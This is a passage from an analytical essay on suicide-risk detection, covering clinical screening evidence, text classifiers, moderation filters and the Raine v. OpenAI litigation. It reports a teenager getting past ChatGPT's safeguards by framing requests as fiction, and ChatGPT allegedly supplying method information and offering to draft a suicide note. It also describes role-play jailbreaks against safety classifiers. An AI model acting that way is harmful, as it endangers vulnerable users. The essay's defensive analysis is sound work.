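The positive predictive values come from the 29 studies that followed people over time, for an average of about nine years. Among people outside psychiatric care, about 3 in 1,000 of those who expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide during follow-up, and nearly four in five of those who died by suicide had not expressed such thoughts when the researchers' records began.

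McHugh and colleagues found that the odds of suicide were 3.4 times as high among people who had expressed suicidal thoughts as among those who had not. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from lower odds to odds 28 times as high. For suicide plans, the odds were 8.5 times as high, though only four studies measured plans. For a wish to die, they were 3.0 times as high, about the same as for suicidal thoughts in general, so it would be unwise to treat passive ideation as harmless. But only two studies measured a wish to die on its own.

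These predictions are weak partly because suicide is rare even among people who think about it. Another reason is that most of the studies recorded suicidal thoughts once and then followed people for years, although the thoughts can come and go within days or hours. McHugh and colleagues leave open whether measurements closer to the time of death would predict suicide better.

American guidance supports the Columbia scale more strongly than NHS England does. Arnold (2025), in *Assessment and Management of Patients at Risk for Suicide*, summarises a guideline from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense that describes the scale as possibly the most useful screening tool. It also says that positive answers predict less than half of suicide deaths in the general population, that no tool reliably sorts patients by risk, and that current machine learning models are no better than the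 Columbia scale. Military Health System's *Warning Signs and Screening* tells clinicians not to rely on any single instrument. NHS England also accepts specific questions about thoughts, intent and plans as part of a wider conversation. The American and English guidance differ mainly on whether clinicians should give the patient a risk level at the end.

I find NHS England's position on that more convincing, since a label of "low risk" can lead someone to stop asking. The questions are still worth asking. As McHugh and colleagues argue, a patient who expresses suicidal thoughts is telling the clinician how distressed they are, and that matters even if it predicts death poorly. Someone who says "there's not much point any longer" and then answers yes to question 2 needs help now, although they will probably not die by suicide.

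### When the answer is no

A patient's denial of suicidal thoughts is difficult to interpret. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (Psychiatric News, 2021) reports on the psychologist Joseph Obegi's review of 22 studies. The studies looked at denial among people with suicidal thoughts in general, before a suicide, and before and immediately after a suicide attempt. Obegi says that patients often fear being accused of seeking attention, as well as shame and hospitalisation.

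*Risk Factors Proximate to Suicide and Suicide Risk Assessment* (2018) looked back at 157 patients who had died by suicide. It compared those who had denied suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked with those who had admitted them, using what clinicians had observed in the last 30 days of the patients' lives. The design is useful because signs that clinicians saw in both groups could alert them to suicide risk in a patient who denies suicidal thoughts.

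The share of people who deny suicidal thoughts before dying depends heavily on whom researchers count. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* cites a study in which only 8% of adults who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts to their physician, while 27% had not talked about them with a confidant. The 8% isn't directly comparable to the half in Obegi's review, which was about people known to have suicidal thoughts. A study of everyone who died may also include people who had no chance to deny such thoughts because no physician ever asked.

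Some of the denials were probably true. McHugh and colleagues think it likely that many people who died by suicide without having expressed suicidal thoughts began to have them later, closer to their deaths. If a clinician asked such a person too early, better wording wouldn't have helped, but asking again later might have.

NHS England therefore tells practitioners not to take a denial at face value. A sensible reading is that a "no" should lower a clinician's concern without ending it, and should lower it less if other signs conflict with it. A practitioner who disbelieves every "no" has no reason to ask the question. The Military Health System lists saying goodbye and putting one's affairs in order among the warning signs, so a clinician has good reason to keep talking to a patient who does both but denies suicidal thoughts.

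### Can wording alone reveal risk?

Some researchers look for signs of risk in how people write, which would be useful to a classifier that can't ask questions. *Triaging Casual From Critical*, by Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues, cites earlier studies in which people with depression or anxiety used more first-person words such as "I" and "me". It also cites studies that link suicidal thoughts to absolutist words such as "always", "nothing" and "never".

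Such markers describe average differences between groups of people, usually over a lot of text, and a real average difference can be almost no help in interpreting one sentence. "There's not much point any longer" contains none of these words, while "Nothing ever works for me" contains several, even though people also say it about everyday annoyances.

Qadir and colleagues studied private Instagram conversations donated by Americans aged 13 to 21. Human readers had found self-harm or suicide language in conversations from 151 of them and divided these conversations into 2,019 segments. They sorted the segments into talk about the writer's own self-harm or suicidal thoughts, talk about someone else's, and hyperbole. The best model was 99% accurate at telling whether a single message was about self-harm or suicide. Its accuracy fell to 89% when it sorted messages into the three groups, and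 rose to 91% when it could read more of the conversation.

These figures measure agreement with the human readers. Nobody checked whether the people whose statements were labeled "hyperbole" later hurt themselves. The accuracy may also be somewhat inflated. The researchers roughly doubled their data by generating reworded versions of conversations, and if versions of the same conversation ended up in both the training and test data, the test was too easy.

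In *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces*, Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues analysed 59,607 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a support forum on Reddit. They defined "high-risk" posts by language about planning, attempts and explicit intent, so their finding that these posts often referred to planning and attempts was close to guaranteed. Under this definition, someone who wrote only in hints could hardly count as high-risk, however much danger they were in.

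*Surfacing Suicidal Risk Through Simulated Social Interaction* compared people's writing with their own reports of suicidal thoughts. Researchers collected what 79 adults with recent suicidal thoughts typed on their phones. They trained a separate language model on each person's text to imitate their writing, then put the models into simulated conversations. The more risk language a model produced, the more suicidal thoughts the person tended to report in repeated surveys, with a correlation of 0.58. The correlation was almost as strong for neutral small talk, at 0.55. It fell to 0.07 when the researchers matched the models with the wrong people.

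This suggests that ordinary writing can show signs of suicidal thinking even when it is about something else. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation between people, which is high for small talk but far too low for judging an individual. The method also requires a collection of each person's writing, and all 79 people were already known to have had suicidal thoughts.

To find out whether an indirect phrase can signal more urgency than the word "suicide," researchers would have to compare what happened to people who used each kind of language. The Instagram and Reddit studies relied on labels instead, and the phone study on self-reported thoughts. A classifier trained on labels like these learns to reproduce someone's interpretation of a message. Clinicians' labels may be better than other readers', but a clinician who sees only the message still can't ask the writer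 what it means.

### What one message leaves out

A classifier given only the sentence "there's not much point any longer" is in a worse position than a nurse who hears it. Four people in different situations can write those exact words, and the classifier must give all four the same label. A larger model or more training data can improve the estimate of which situation is most common, but can't identify which of the four wrote the message.

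Reading the earlier conversation helps if it contains the answer, but it often won't, because people seldom mention past attempts, intentions and reasons for living unless someone asks. That may be one reason the extra context in the Instagram study improved accuracy by only two percentage points. A chatbot can ask, at least in principle, which gives it an advantage over the classifier that monitors it.

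Repeated observation is harder to reproduce. The children's hospital could identify its 74 contradictory answers only because it had records of earlier visits. A system that assesses each message or conversation separately would have accepted those denials.

Clinicians who can question a patient for an hour are still poor at predicting who will die by suicide, so it makes little sense to expect a classifier to do so from one line of text. A more realistic job for the classifier is to flag remarks that might be about suicide and that somebody should ask the person about.

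## Can a person in crisis also be evading a filter?

Yes, and the best-documented case is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents and OpenAI are in court over who is responsible for his death, but both say he was suicidal and worked around ChatGPT's safeguards.

### The family's case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. Their lawyers at Edelson PC set out the allegations in the *First Amended Complaint*. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was telling it that life was meaningless and that knowing he could end his life calmed him. His parents say that ChatGPT began giving him information about suicide methods in January 2025 and offered to draft a suicide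 note five days before his death. Adam also wrote to ChatGPT that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to.

The family blames the product's design. According to their lawyers, OpenAI originally had ChatGPT refuse when users asked about self-harm. In May 2024 the company instead told it to give these users space to feel heard, never to quit the conversation, and not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked for "extra care in risky situations". The lawyers say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language. The timing is weak evidence that the February change caused this increase, since a worsening crisis could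 also have produced it.

ChatGPT did show Adam helpline messages, but Tangermann's *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong* reports his parents' argument that he easily bypassed them by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions. At one point, they say, he claimed to be building a character. EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms* also reports the lawsuit's complaint that fictional role-play was enough to get past the emergency protocols.

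Kashmir Hill (2025) reported in the New York Times article *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* that Adam got the idea of saying his requests were for writing from ChatGPT, which had told him it could provide information about suicide for that purpose. If so, he was using an exception the product had offered him, and calling this "evasion" is slightly unfair.

The family's best evidence may be the end of Adam's last conversation with ChatGPT. When he described his preparations, it replied, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." A language model can produce that sentence even if no safety system has detected danger, but it is hard to see how anyone could have mistaken the exchange for work on a novel.

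### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company's lawyers said ChatGPT had pointed Adam to support more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. It attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product.

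OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that Adam had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family quoted his chats selectively and that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal. A December update added that the family wanted only some of them to stay sealed.

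Many people who ask for help with a dark story really are writing one, and a chatbot can't check who is. If a user gives a false reason for his request, the company can fairly say that its chatbot answered a different question from the one he had in mind. And we can't tell from one death what would have happened to a teenager with a long history of suicidal thoughts if he had never opened ChatGPT.

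But some of OpenAI's evidence also helps the family. ChatGPT referred the teenager to support more than 100 times, which suggests it had plenty of signs that he was in danger. He had also typed his history of suicidal thoughts into the chat. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News report, quotes OpenAI as also blaming the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". He may have disguised the purpose of a particular question while his distress was obvious, but that disguise would have hidden much less than the word "misuse" suggests.

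The same report mentions an instruction to assume users' "best intentions" and not ask them to clarify their intent, which is nearly the opposite of what clinicians are taught. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, says OpenAI is faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The terms of use matter in court, but they are little help in assessing risk. Most people who break a rule against using a chatbot for suicide will be suicidal.

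Safeguards can also fail when nobody is trying to get past them. Information Age quotes OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but give an unsafe answer after many messages over a long period. Adam's conversations were very long, and without the full transcripts, outsiders can't tell how many of the failures happened because he gave a false reason for asking and how many happened because of the length.

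According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’*, the family's proposed remedies include age verification and automatically ending any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm. Users could not get past the second rule by giving a reason such as "It's for a character", but it would also cut off people in crisis.

### The lawsuit in late 2026

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. He paused all the cases until a coordinating trial judge was in place. Later that month, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment while the facts came out in court.

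The litigation has grown since then. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that in July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, filed new suits that it expected to join the same proceeding. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately that month. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states describe some of OpenAI's guardrails as easy to circumvent in their complaints.

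No ruling had yet been reported on whether Adam's workarounds reduce OpenAI's responsibility. A ruling would settle who is liable, but either way, a person at serious risk gave false reasons for his questions.

### Rewording on social media

People were disguising posts about self-harm and eating disorders long before they had chatbots. Instagram blocked searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. In *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to altered spellings of the moderated tags, and that the spellings became more complex over time. Groups that used the altered tags showed 15 to 30% more participation and support than those using the originals. Their posts also had more tags that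 suggested self-harm and vulnerability.

The restrictions may have made things worse by pushing people into smaller and more intense groups. But the most committed users were probably also the most willing to learn a new spelling. If so, the altered tags would have attracted more troubled content even if the restrictions had changed nobody's behaviour. The study can't separate these explanations, but under either one, the people still evading moderation were no less vulnerable as a group than the rest.

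*This Post Will Just Get Taken Down* (Chancellor, Lin and De Choudhury, 2016) examined more than 30,000 posts promoting eating disorders that had once been public on Instagram. Posts that had since disappeared showed more dangerous behaviour, self-harm and vulnerability than those that stayed up. Users had probably deleted some of the missing posts themselves, so the difference doesn't reliably show what moderators remove. A classifier built to tell missing posts from surviving ones was right only 69% of the time.

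*Understanding the Language of Self-Harm on Instagram* (Moreno, Ton and colleagues, 2016) examined the other tags on 201 public posts that used one altered self-harm hashtag. It found 10 ambiguous tags that people used for self-harm. Search results for one of these rose from about 900,000 to more than 1.5 million between two checks. Instagram showed a warning for only about a third of the relevant tags. Some of the tags were ordinary English words, which a platform could hardly block without hiding many harmless posts.

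These figures are counts of posts and search results. They don't measure how many people were involved or how many were in danger, and they are now a decade old.

The best-known recent substitute for "kill" and for words about suicide is "unalive", which spread on TikTok. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators about such words. The creators tried to predict how the platform's software would classify a video, then chose words that would keep it up while letting the right audience find it. They generally saw this as a defence against unfair moderation. The interviews explain well why creators use these words, but 19 people are too few to show how common any one reason is, and the researchers were not studying suicide risk.

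"Unalive" has also moved into everyday speech. *Algospeak* (2025), by the linguist Adam Aleksic, describes schoolchildren using it offline. A 13-year-old who types it to a chatbot may think it is the normal word.

### One wording, several motives

Detecting the word "unalive" provides very little evidence of why a person chose it. A girl might use it in a video about her brother's death because she is afraid TikTok will take the video down. She would be evading a filter, but not to get anything the filter is meant to withhold.

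She might use the same word with a chatbot because she wants to talk about her own suicidal thoughts without setting off an alarm. The therapy clients who hid such thoughts for fear of being hospitalised had a similar motive. Someone who has already seen the hotline message several times might also reword a message to get a conversation instead, though nobody seems to have counted how many people do this. Avoiding the hotline does not mean they are in less danger, since some may have called it before and found it unhelpful.

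Another user might choose the word to get information that the chatbot would otherwise refuse to give. Safety filters are built to counter this motive, which a bored teenager, a person testing the system and someone planning their own death can all share.

One person can have several motives at once. According to his family, Adam Raine was looking for information that ChatGPT should have withheld, and he also wanted someone at home to notice and stop him. Labeling some of his questions "evasion" would have been correct, but it would have missed his wish to be stopped.

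### Cues that might separate them

The best-tested cue is whether a writer is talking about themselves. Qadir and colleagues built an Instagram model to separate such talk from talk about others and from hyperbole. It did far better than always choosing the most common label, which would have been right only about half the time.

That result is of limited use here. The "self" category covered explicit disclosures, so the study offers little evidence about people who hint. It also didn't label whether writers were trying to get past a filter. The model can help identify whom a message is about, but it hasn't been tested on why the writer phrased it that way. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. The text reports 1,262 conversation segments of self-disclosure and 498 of hyperbole, while a table reverses the two numbers. Finally, the researchers removed very common words before training.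 Standard lists of such words include "I" and "my", so the model may have lacked the clearest sign of whom a message was about.

Personal detail is a related cue, but novelists also give their characters plenty of it. A more telling sign might be a character whose life matches what the user has said about their own. Adam had told ChatGPT that his dog and his grandmother had recently died. If a user who had said that asked for a story about a boy grieving for the same two losses, the fact that it was fiction would be much less reassuring. This idea is plausible but untested, and a system could only detect the match if it kept the earlier messages, which would reduce the user's privacy.

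Persistence after a refusal is good evidence that someone wants the withheld material, but much weaker evidence of why they want it. Someone may try three versions of a question for fun, out of curiosity, or out of desperation during a crisis. Persistence therefore helps to detect evasion, but doesn't show on its own whether the person is safe.

The user's request is probably the most useful of these cues, although it hasn't been tested. A farewell scene needs a reason for the goodbye, the character's feelings and some sense of what happens to the people left behind. It almost never needs practical information that would work in real life. A user who rejects everything that would improve the scene and keeps asking for the practical information is no longer really asking for help with fiction. This doesn't show that the user is suicidal, since a hostile or curious user might do the same, but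 the system should withhold the information in all three cases.

Changes of subject are harder to interpret. Someone testing a chatbot's limits might move from suicide to other forbidden topics, while a person in crisis might go back to a break-up or a bad week. But people in crisis also ask ordinary questions. Adam used the same chatbot for geometry, Spanish grammar and California driving rules, so a return to those subjects would have been poor evidence that the danger had passed.

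### Does evasion change the estimate of risk?

Whether proof of evasion should raise or lower the estimate depends on how often people at risk evade filters compared with everyone else:

odds of risk after seeing evasion = odds before × (share of at-risk users who evade ÷ share of other users who evade)

Take 10,000 people who have asked a chatbot for a scene about suicide and received a refusal, and suppose that 200 of them, or 2%, are at risk. Some then disguise the request and try again. The percentages below are invented, to show how much the answer can move:

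| At-risk users who try again in disguise | Other users who do so | Share at risk among those who try again |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 9.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 2% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.4% |

No published study gives the percentages, so nobody can say with confidence which row is most accurate. The Instagram research suggests it is the first, because the groups that kept rewording their tags also posted more about self-harm. But that research covers eating disorders more than suicide, and it examined people's posts without assessing the people.

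There is a reasonable argument for the last row. People who try to break chatbots for fun may make up a large share of all evasion, and some of them invent emotional stories to make a refusal feel cruel. If a user's sad story is part of a trick, it is little evidence of how they feel. When a user sends hundreds of disguised requests about weapons, drugs and suicide in an afternoon, the evidence of evasion probably should lower our estimate of how likely they are to be suicidal.

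Outside cases like that, the argument is weaker than it looks. Someone who wants forbidden information about suicide has little to gain by pretending to be suicidal, because that makes a chatbot more careful. They have much more to gain by pretending to be safe, so the false statement is more likely to be "it's for a character" than "I don't want to be here anymore". Discovering that someone disguised a request should therefore reduce trust mainly in their reassurances, and much less in what they said earlier about their own distress.

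When a user says "I'm writing a novel," that is a decent reason to think they are probably fine. Once the claim looks false, that reason is gone, and the remaining explanations include curiosity, mischief and a real crisis. The system should then usually raise its estimate of the chance that the user is in crisis. How much to raise it is uncertain, and the estimate may still be low for a user with no other signs of distress.

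The estimated probability of a crisis should rise further when the person has already disclosed suicidal thoughts. On the Columbia scale, having thought about a method moves someone from low to moderate risk, and a disguised request for information about methods may be a sign of such thinking. The consequences of a mistake are also more serious, because the person is closer to getting something dangerous. That would be a reason for more care even if the probability of a crisis stayed the same.

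If his family's account is right, Adam Raine had been telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts for some time before he said he was building a character. Writing fiction was therefore a poor explanation for his question, and an even worse one if OpenAI is right that he was disguising his intentions.

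## Why do classifiers built to stop misuse mishandle indirect distress?

Developers build most safety classifiers to keep a chatbot from producing harmful text or helping someone do harm. A classifier can do this well and still miss a person who hints at suicide, because it wasn't designed to detect suicide risk. If it does flag the person's message, the system may respond as though they were an attacker.

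### What the labels cover

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that scores text and images against 13 categories of harmful content, three of which concern self-harm (*Moderation*). *Llama Guard* (2023) originally defined the self-harm category of Meta's classifier as covering statements that encourage, condone or enable self-harm.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have a much narrower focus, which is knowledge that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one filter for users' messages and another for replies. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permitted content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor, which has the same focus.

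Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, sorted 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies by what their definitions describe. Of these, 104 describe a model's output, 25 a user's intent, and 15 a user's situation or the effect on the user. The other 30 were too vague to sort, mostly because they had no published definition. By their count, OpenAI's intent label is the only intent label in a working classifier that concerns the user's own safety. This is slightly unfair to NVIDIA, because the audit counts its suicide category as output even though the category includes "expressions of self-harm intent".

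| System | Purpose | Coverage of self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Flag harmful content in many kinds of app | Content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm; speakers who express that they are harming themselves or intend to; instructions or encouragement |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Flag text that breaks a list of content rules | Replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm |
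| Constitutional classifiers | Withhold dangerous weapons knowledge | None |

Constitutional classifiers look for information that is dangerous whoever asks for it, so they should not be faulted for missing a suicidal user. The evidence they need is usually in the conversation. In a month-long trial on Claude's real traffic, the newer system flagged only 0.05% of queries. A farewell story is different because whether it discloses distress depends on the life of the person who asked for it.

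Llama Guard's mismatch is easier to overlook because one of its categories has suicide in the name. But that category covers content that enables or encourages suicide, and a user who writes that she wants to die is doing neither. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that developers can replace the category descriptions with their own, so a developer could add one for users in distress. That wouldn't retrain the model, and the developer would still have to test whether it worked.

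OpenAI's endpoint comes closest. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports scores of 0.826 for the intent label and 0.673 for the instructions label, on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. The measure depends on how common each category is in the test data, so these scores don't prove that intent is easier to detect. The definition of intent also leaves out someone who only hopes not to wake up tomorrow, because they haven't expressed an intention to do anything.

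The difference in target is therefore well documented. We can't tell from the definitions how many people classifiers miss because of this difference, since a model may flag text that its definition doesn't cover.

### How many crises do general filters miss?

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter made by the health company Verily with OpenAI's endpoint and an NVIDIA guardrail. The researchers used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of which described a mental health crisis, and two clinicians labelled the messages.

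| Filter | Sensitivity | Specificity | Crises missed, of 900 | False alarms, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 99.9% | 523 | 1 |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 217 | 220 |

Verily tested its own product on messages it had created, and eight of the nine researchers work for the company and own shares in it. The test also suited Verily's filter, because the messages covered crises such as abuse, neglect, psychosis and substance misuse, and OpenAI's endpoint has no label for several of these. The endpoint's sensitivity ranged from 9.7% for one type of crisis to 91.6% for another.

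On a second set of 794 messages, all from a collection about suicide and self-harm, sensitivity was 88.2% for OpenAI's classifier, 90.7% for NVIDIA's (which was trained on some of those messages) and 98.2% for Verily's. Much of OpenAI's poor result on the first set therefore seems to come from types of crisis its classifier was never meant to detect. This is good evidence that the training target matters, but it concerns the type of crisis more than how indirectly people speak.

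The comparison provides very little evidence about how the filters handle indirect distress. Only 8.9% of the crisis messages, about 80, were ambiguous, and Nelson and colleagues give no separate results for them. The 900 harmless messages covered topics such as appointments, insurance and diet. None of the filters had to distinguish a novelist's farewell scene from a real farewell, so a specificity of 99% doesn't show that any of them could.

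### How much harder is implicit language?

In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) measured how detection changes when people express suicidal thoughts indirectly. They trained BERT, a small language model, to separate posts on a Reddit suicide forum from posts on a forum for teenagers, then tested it on 1,605 posts that conveyed suicidal thoughts only indirectly. They also tested two larger models on both the forum posts and the indirect posts, prompting them to judge like a balanced expert.

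| Detector | Sensitivity, mostly explicit posts | Sensitivity, implicit posts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5, "expert" prompt | 84.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, "expert" prompt | 90.5% | 94.0% |

GPT-5 missed nearly half of the implicit posts, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did better on them than on the explicit ones. The difference is probably due partly to how readily each model flagged posts. When the researchers told GPT-5 to flag anything doubtful, it caught 99% of the implicit posts, but the results imply that only about 55% of its flags on the Reddit test were correct. GPT-5 could evidently detect something in the implicit posts, but the balanced prompt set too high a threshold for flagging them.

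The drop for BERT is also hard to interpret. A language model wrote the implicit posts, which were on average more than twice as long as the Reddit ones. BERT processed at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per post, and the implicit posts averaged 420, so the ends of many were probably cut off. Since every implicit post was suicidal, a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The same problem affects the researchers' own system, which passes uncertain posts from BERT to a group of other models and caught over 99% of the implicit posts.

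All of these detectors were meant to identify suicidal thoughts. A filter meant to identify harmful requests would presumably have at least as much difficulty detecting hints, but Song and colleagues didn't test one.

### One topic, several situations

A classifier that detects self-harm as a topic may still fail to identify who was involved or when it happened. OpenAI's general self-harm label covers depictions, so it can apply to a memoir of an attempt 20 years ago, a woman's account of her brother's self-harm and a message from someone in immediate danger.

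Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested OpenAI's endpoint on 516 posts from the same Reddit suicide forum. A psychiatrist had sorted the posts into four levels: a mention without personal risk, such as worry about a friend; passive thoughts or serious distress; active thoughts with signs of planning; and an attempt or immediate danger. The researchers converted the endpoint's scores into the same levels.

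F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1. For mentions without personal risk, the endpoint's F1 was about 0.4, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.786 with a prompt containing the psychiatrist's definitions. The better of two conversions also put 21 of the 54 posts with passive thoughts and 69 of the 123 with signs of planning into the most severe level.

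The endpoint looked much better at separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones, with an F1 of 0.860. But 335 of the 516 posts were in the higher two levels, so putting every post in the higher group would have scored 0.787. A simple model based on word frequencies scored 0.858, which suggests that vocabulary alone was enough for most of this task.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. Its scores measure confidence that a text belongs to a category, and Krishnan and colleagues converted them into severity levels using cut-offs they chose by hand. The psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the prompt for the competing models. Even so, the study shows that a topic score is a poor guide to whether a writer is describing their own risk. It doesn't test whether classifiers confuse past with present, because the most severe level includes both past and imminent attempts.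 That part of the mechanism remains an inference from the definitions.

A scheme with finer levels can have the same problem if the levels measure how offensive the content is. *BingoGuard* (2025), which grades harmful text by severity, puts "fantasies or wishes of self-harm" at the same level as content that mocks victims of suicide. A website might want to remove both, but it may need to offer help to the person thinking about self-harm and ban the person mocking victims.

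Researchers can write labels that make these distinctions. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test labelled by clinicians, separates passive from active ideation and past from ongoing crises. *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) has separate rules for indirect despair, denials, idioms and mentions of other people. Its rule for other people treats someone else's self-harm as little or no risk to the user. This could miss users at risk, because some people who ask about a suicidal friend are asking about themselves.

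### Messages without their history

Many filters score one message at a time. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one such classifier, and its error analysis includes prompts that are harmless alone but harmful in a conversation the classifier wasn't given. The best example involving distress rather than misuse is the Ash user who explained a private code for self-harm and later wrote only in the code. A filter that reads each message separately could not decode those later messages, however well it recognized suicidal language.

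Single-message filters probably miss some people for this reason, but one user's case can't show how many, and nobody seems to have measured it.

Classifiers can take context into account, as Anthropic's newer constitutional classifiers show. Attackers had beaten the older version by getting replies that looked harmless without the question, so Anthropic switched to a classifier that reads the reply together with the conversation. Testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, though the comparison is imprecise because they found only two in the newer classifier and 13 in the older one.

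Cost used to be a stronger reason to read messages separately. The first version that read replies in context cost about 50% more to run than the older system, partly because it used a larger model. The final version cost less than a twentieth as much as the older system. But much of the later saving came from reusing Claude's internal calculations, which an outside developer who calls a moderation service can't do.

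### Learning to distrust fiction

Safety researchers have a good reason to train classifiers on disguised requests. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 caught only 51.3% of the harmful prompts in a test that used disguises such as role-play and fiction. They raised this to 92.1% by training it on 1,000 prompts, each with a short explanation of any disguise and of whether the request was harmful.

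False alarms also rose, from 34 to 142 among 945 harmless prompts, although the paper's rates imply a starting figure nearer 44. The new false alarms were prompts that used fiction or role-play, or discussed computer security. In one, the user asked the chatbot to act as an editor and review a controversial academic article.

The overall figure doesn't show how concentrated the damage was. The reported rates imply that the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from roughly 7% to 28% among those written in the style of a disguised request. A novelist or a person speaking through a character would write prompts like these, while someone who asks plain questions would hardly notice the change.

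This is the clearest evidence for any of the mechanisms, because it compares the same model's results on the same test before and after training. But the test covered many kinds of harm, and nobody has repeated it on stories by suicidal people. The training set may also have contributed to the problem, since 773 of its 1,000 prompts were harmful.

*GLiGuard* includes "roleplay bypass" and "hypothetical bypass" among its labels. Both definitions refer to the user's purpose of getting a reply that the system would otherwise refuse. The classifier has only the wording, so it must infer that purpose. It can mistake harmless fiction for evasion or miss a real attempt, and in the paper's tests it missed some harmful requests that were well hidden in long fictional stories.

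Better training data can reduce these mistakes. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training on harmless prompts that look dangerous, including figures of speech and dark themes in fiction. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a classifier that wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless prompts with alarming language, such as a student asking how not to "bomb" a test. Safety classifiers can now do more than react to alarming words. But the student means no harm and is in no danger, and a classifier can learn to allow such prompts without learning to recognize a metaphor that signals danger.

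### A response meant for attackers

When someone has just taken the risk of speaking about suicide, a refusal may confirm to them that they shouldn't have. Lin and colleagues defend their extra false alarms by saying that a false positive "merely results in an unnecessary refusal", which is fair when the refusal only means that someone's article didn't get reviewed.

Labeling distress correctly doesn't ensure that the user gets help. If OpenAI's intent label correctly identifies a suicidal user but the app responds by blocking the message, the user still gets no help. Egal and Taskin claim that every classifier they audited produces a flag whose function is to block, filter or refuse.

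OpenAI tells developers in its documentation not to treat scores as automatic blocking decisions. It suggests using them to filter content, send requests for review and intervene with accounts that submit flagged content. Review could lead to help, but intervening with accounts makes much more sense for a persistent attacker than for someone who returns to a chatbot every night during a crisis. Both could collect the same number of flags.

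The documentation also warns that a refusal or other safety-focused reply can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. An app that automatically blocks flagged replies could therefore withhold one meant to help the user.

These are inferences from how the systems work. None of this research measured what happened to suicidal people after a refusal or an account penalty. Companies can also respond to the same flags in better ways, as Anthropic does with its helpline banner.

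### Two messages through the same filter

A developer might use a general filter that scores each message separately, was further trained on disguised requests, and makes the chatbot refuse any message it flags. One user writes that she is lying on a hospital stretcher and slowly realising that nobody is coming, the image one of the Brazilian women used. Another asks for the story in which a character says goodbye to everyone, and mentions that the character is about to end her life. Nobody has published a test of these two messages, so the table gives predictions based on the mechanisms.

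| Step | The stretcher message | The farewell story |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the text with the labels | It contains no harmful request and no stated intent, so the scores are probably low | It depicts suicide, so the general self-harm score may be high |
| Take account of history | The filter doesn't see that she called herself a burden yesterday | The filter doesn't see that the character's life matches the user's own |
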